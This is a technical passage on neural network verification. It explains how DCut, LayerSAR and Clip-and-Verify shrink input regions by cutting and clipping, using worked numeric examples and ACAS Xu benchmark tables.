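Changing the axes amounts to adding a linear layer in front of the network. In the two-input network, the new coordinates could be s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. The half where neuron a is active is then the box 0 ≤ s ≤ 4, −4 ≤ t ≤ 4. Neuron b receives −s, which is never positive there, so it is inactive. The margin is 5 − s, which is at least 1. The other half works the same way, so the proof needs two pieces, while ReluVal needs four.

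The new box can include points outside the original one. For example, s = 4 and t = 4 give x₁ = 4, twice its upper limit. DCut therefore makes a second pass in the original coordinates. On the max(x, y) network, the bound is still 1.5 after the cut, and the second pass, with the neuron marked as active, lowers it to 1.

### Why DCut is usually slower

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the instances but finished sooner in only 11.58%. On one instance of property 1, DCut proved the property with 17,532 verified pieces, while ReluVal needed 621,592. On an instance of property 3, DCut needed 64 and ReluVal 33,000.

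DCut's longer running times are attributed to its linear programs. Each is small, because it contains only the network's inputs and the cuts made so far, but there are many of them. Finding the lower and upper limits of five coordinates takes ten linear programs, and a cut can leave three pieces. DCut also bounds each piece twice. ReluVal only halves one input range and repeats its fast interval passes, so DCut has to solve far fewer subproblems to be as fast.

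Most of the instances were also so easy that there were few subproblems to avoid. DCut finished 90.62% of all instances in under 10 seconds, and those took 0.69 seconds on average.

The subproblem counts also overstate the benefit of slanted cuts. DCut uses Neurify's relaxation, which is tighter than ReluVal's, so some of the reduction must come from better bounds. An experiment with upright cuts and the same relaxation would separate the two effects.

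The cuts helped much more on property 3 than on property 1. DCut needed fewer subproblems on all 39 instances of property 3, and its verified pieces were shallower on average in 87.17% of them. On property 1, it needed fewer subproblems on 86.36% of the 44 instances, and its verified pieces were shallower on average in 22.72%. Hjort and Rezine suspect that slanted cuts suit properties that depend on a strong correlation between some of the inputs, and they suggest using methods that need less computation for other properties.

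### LayerSAR: start with the earliest unstable layer

LayerSAR also cuts along neuron boundaries, but it keeps the original axes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022), who present it in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, built it on Neurify. It stores an upright box together with a list of linear constraints on the inputs, and repeats these steps:

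1. Bound the network over the box with symbolic intervals.
2. If the bounds don't settle the property, use a linear program to look for an input that meets all the constraints and at which the output's linear bound still allows a violation. If there is none, the subproblem is proved.
3. If there is one, run the network on it. If it is not a real counterexample, add the condition that the bound allows a violation to the list, because only those inputs still need checking.
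4. Find the first layer that contains an unstable neuron, choose the neuron there with the widest range, and cut where its input is zero.
5. In each piece, recompute the lower and upper limit of every input with two linear programs.

The choice of layer in step 4 matters because all neurons in earlier layers are already stable. The chosen neuron's input is therefore an exact linear function of the network's inputs, so the cut fixes the neuron's state in every piece.

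An input cut placed where the linear bound on a later-layer neuron is zero can miss the point where the neuron switches. Let x run from −1 to 1, let p = ReLU(x), and let q = ReLU(4p − 1). The linear upper bound on p is (x + 1)/2, so the upper bound on q's input is 2x + 1, which is zero at x = −0.5. But q switches on at x = 0.25, so a cut at −0.5 leaves q unstable in the upper piece.

Each LayerSAR cut fixes at least one more neuron, so the search never goes deeper than the number of initially unstable neurons. DCut picks neurons using a score computed backward from the output, and Hjort and Rezine note that DCut isn't guaranteed to finish.

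Yin and colleagues tested LayerSAR on the first four ACAS Xu properties for all 45 networks, with an hour for each of the 180 problems. They counted a timeout as an hour:

| Verifier | Solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| LayerSAR | 180 | 188 s |
| nnenum | 180 | 400 s |
| Venus2 | 180 | 527 s |
| Venus | 180 | 15,189 s |
| Neurify | 175 | 21,443 s |
| Marabou | 154 | 159,123 s |
| Planet | 132 | 218,705 s |

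Venus and Venus2 are based on mixed-integer programming. LayerSAR's lead over Neurify is the most relevant comparison because the two share code, but LayerSAR also has a tighter relaxation and tests more inputs for counterexamples. The tighter relaxation accounts for a factor of only about 1.4.

Shrinking the box matters far more. When Yin and colleagues recomputed the limits of only one input after each cut, the number of subproblems rose from 1.16 million to 1.48 billion, and the total time rose from 188 seconds to about five days. The average time per subproblem also rose, from about 0.16 to 0.30 milliseconds, even though each needed fewer linear programs, perhaps because deeper branches carry longer lists of constraints. Here the extra linear programs clearly save more time than they take.

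The box can still be shrunk more often than necessary. Shrinking it after every cut was fastest on properties 1 and 2, but shrinking it after every second cut was slightly better on properties 3 and 4.

Yin and colleagues also report that starting with the first unstable layer was 26 times faster than choosing neurons by their dependencies and 38 times faster than choosing them by gradient. These figures exaggerate the benefit because the researchers let the other two rules cut each neuron only once. A neuron in a later layer may need several cuts, and those two rules left 20 and 21 problems unsolved.

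With 784 inputs, step 5 takes 1,568 linear programs for each piece. On three small digit classifiers, LayerSAR did well at the smallest perturbation radii, but at moderate radii its looser bounds made it worse than nnenum and Venus2 at proving images safe. At larger radii it found more counterexamples than either of those tools.

### Clipping a box without a linear programming solver

Clip-and-Verify, the addition to alpha-beta-CROWN by Zhou and colleagues, also shrinks boxes with linear constraints, but it replaces the linear programs with a formula. Their worked example is a network with two inputs, where x₁ runs from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1:

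p = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6
q = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7
f = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)

Suppose the property is f > −2.5. It is true, because the lowest value of f is −1, at the corner (2, 1). On the whole box, p lies between −2 and 22 and q between −13 and 5. Using p as the lower line for ReLU(p) and the usual upper line for ReLU(q) gives

f ≥ (78 − 7x₁ − 121x₂)/18.

The right-hand side falls to −3.17 at (2, 1), so the proof fails. An ordinary verifier would now cut the box and start again on both halves. But the same inequality already proves the property wherever 7x₁ + 121x₂ < 123. Only inputs with

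7x₁ + 121x₂ ≥ 123

still need checking. Since x₁ is at most 2, these inputs have x₂ ≥ (123 − 14)/121, or about 0.90. Since x₂ is at most 1, they also have x₁ ≥ (123 − 121)/7, or about 0.29. The box that remains has x₁ between 0.29 and 2 and x₂ between 0.90 and 1, which is about 2% of the original area.

On this smaller box the same relaxation gives a lower bound of about −1.08, which completes the proof without a single cut.

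The general rule follows the same steps. If the unproved inputs satisfy a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c ≤ 0, then the new limit on xᵢ is

(−c − the smallest possible sum of the other terms)/aᵢ.

The new limit is an upper limit if aᵢ is positive and a lower limit if aᵢ is negative, and the verifier uses it only if it is tighter than the old one. The result is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the unproved inputs. The number of operations needed to find it is proportional to the number of input dimensions. If a lower limit exceeds the matching upper limit, the piece contains no unproved inputs and the verifier can discard it.

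Clipping works better after a cut than before it. If the verifier first cuts x₁ at 0.5 in the example, the lower half has x₁ ≤ 0.5, so its unproved inputs have x₂ ≥ (123 − 3.5)/121, or about 0.99. Clipping the whole box first would give only x₂ ≥ 0.90 in both halves. Zhou and colleagues therefore pass the parent's linear bound to both halves and clip each one separately.

An activation split also supplies constraints. If the verifier splits on p, the inactive case requires x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. The same rule gives x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7. On that box q is at most −2.71, so in this case one activation split makes both neurons stable. For a neuron in a later layer, the verifier uses linear bounds on the neuron's input, as DCut does.

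### Clipping the neurons directly

A clipped box still includes inputs that violate the constraint. Zhou and colleagues call this method relaxed clipping, and they add a more precise one, complete clipping, which applies the constraint to each neuron's bounds. It uses the same kind of multiplier as *Beta-CROWN*. For any β ≥ 0, the inactive case p ≤ 0 implies

q ≤ q − βp.

With β = 5, the x₁ terms cancel and the right-hand side is 34x₂ − 37, which is at most −3. This bound equals the exact maximum of q under the constraint and is slightly tighter than the −2.71 from the clipped box.

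For a single constraint, the verifier can find the best β without gradient steps. The bound is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input becomes zero, which happens here at β = 1/7 and β = 5. The verifier sorts these points and stops at the one where the slope changes sign. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which always gives a valid bound but not always the best one.

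On a hard ACAS Xu instance, a round of this calculation took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds when limited to ten iterations, and its bounds were only slightly more accurate.

### Whether clipping pays

Zhou and colleagues report the number of subproblems and the total time on three benchmarks solved with input cuts. In the table, "box" means relaxed clipping after each cut, and "box and neurons" adds complete clipping. The last column divides time by subproblems and compares the result with alpha-beta-CROWN without clipping:

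| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time | Relative time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov conditions | None | 142.3 million | 115 s | 1 |
| | Box | 66.4 million | 98 s | 1.8 |
| | Box and neurons | 5.3 million | 84 s | 19.5 |
| ACAS Xu | None | 7.2 million | 281 s | 1 |
| | Box | 2.6 million | 150 s | 1.5 |
| | Box and neurons | 1.5 million | 169 s | 2.8 |
| nn4sys | None | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 1 |
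| | Box | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 1.4 |
| | Box and neurons | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 3.7 |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems most on the Lyapunov conditions, by 96%, but the total time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Clipping only the box saved time on all three benchmarks. The last column is a rough guide, because the total times probably include fixed costs such as start-up, which make up a larger share of the total when there are few subproblems.

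The averages also don't show how uneven the gains are. On the easier ACAS Xu instances, the verifier took about a second with or without clipping. On one hard instance, box clipping cut the time from 19.2 seconds to 2.6, and complete clipping cut it to 3.6. Another timed out without clipping and took 6.9 seconds with complete clipping.

Complete clipping helps most on very long searches. The planar quadrotor proof took about 22 hours with complete clipping and 58 hours with box clipping alone. Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 2.6 billion to 1.1 billion, and the average time per subproblem fell slightly.

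On image classifiers, where the verifier splits on activations, Zhou and colleagues rely on complete clipping. Clipping the box probably helps little when thousands of pixels can vary, because the other pixels can usually offset a change in any one. On a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, complete clipping raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126. The average number of subproblems per proof fell from 1,536 to 153, but the average time fell only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds.

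Clipping every unstable neuron can take more time than it saves. On another image classifier, clipping the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and left the time almost unchanged, at 4.2 seconds. Clipping all the unstable neurons reduced the average to 1,882 but took 8.2 seconds and caused a timeout.

### Dividing the input among processors

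A verifier that splits on activations can also use input cuts to create parallel jobs:

1. Cut the input box k times on every branch, which gives 2^k boxes.
2. Give each box to a separate worker, which runs a complete search with activation cuts inside it.
3. Report a proof once every worker has finished, or a counterexample as soon as one worker finds it.

The workers don't need to exchange results. Each starts with a smaller box, so some neurons that were unstable in the original problem are already stable.

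Splitting a problem into parallel jobs can produce an answer sooner even if it increases the total work. Suppose a verifier divides a problem into 64 boxes for 64 processors, and each box takes a tenth as long as the original problem. The answer arrives ten times sooner, but the total work rises by a factor of 6.4, so a single processor would take 6.4 times as long as it would without splitting. With many inputs, the six cuts that produce 64 boxes may hardly affect the number of unstable neurons. Each box could then take almost as long as the original problem, and the extra processors would save little time.

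A proof isn't complete until the slowest box is finished, so other workers can sit idle, as they did in ReluVal's uneven searches. A verifier can reduce this idle time by splitting any box that takes too long and distributing the pieces among the workers, although it may lose the work already done on that box.

Yin and colleagues describe both Marabou and Venus2 as using input splitting. They ran Marabou in its divide-and-conquer mode, and it solved 154 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. They set it to use 64 cores, but the computer had only eight, so the result is a poor test of running jobs in parallel.

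Running LayerSAR in parallel on that computer sped it up modestly, with total time falling from 473 seconds with one thread to 262 with 16 and 188 with 128. Even with one thread it was faster than Venus2 with many, so most of its advantage over the slower verifiers came from the cuts and the clipped boxes rather than from parallel processing.
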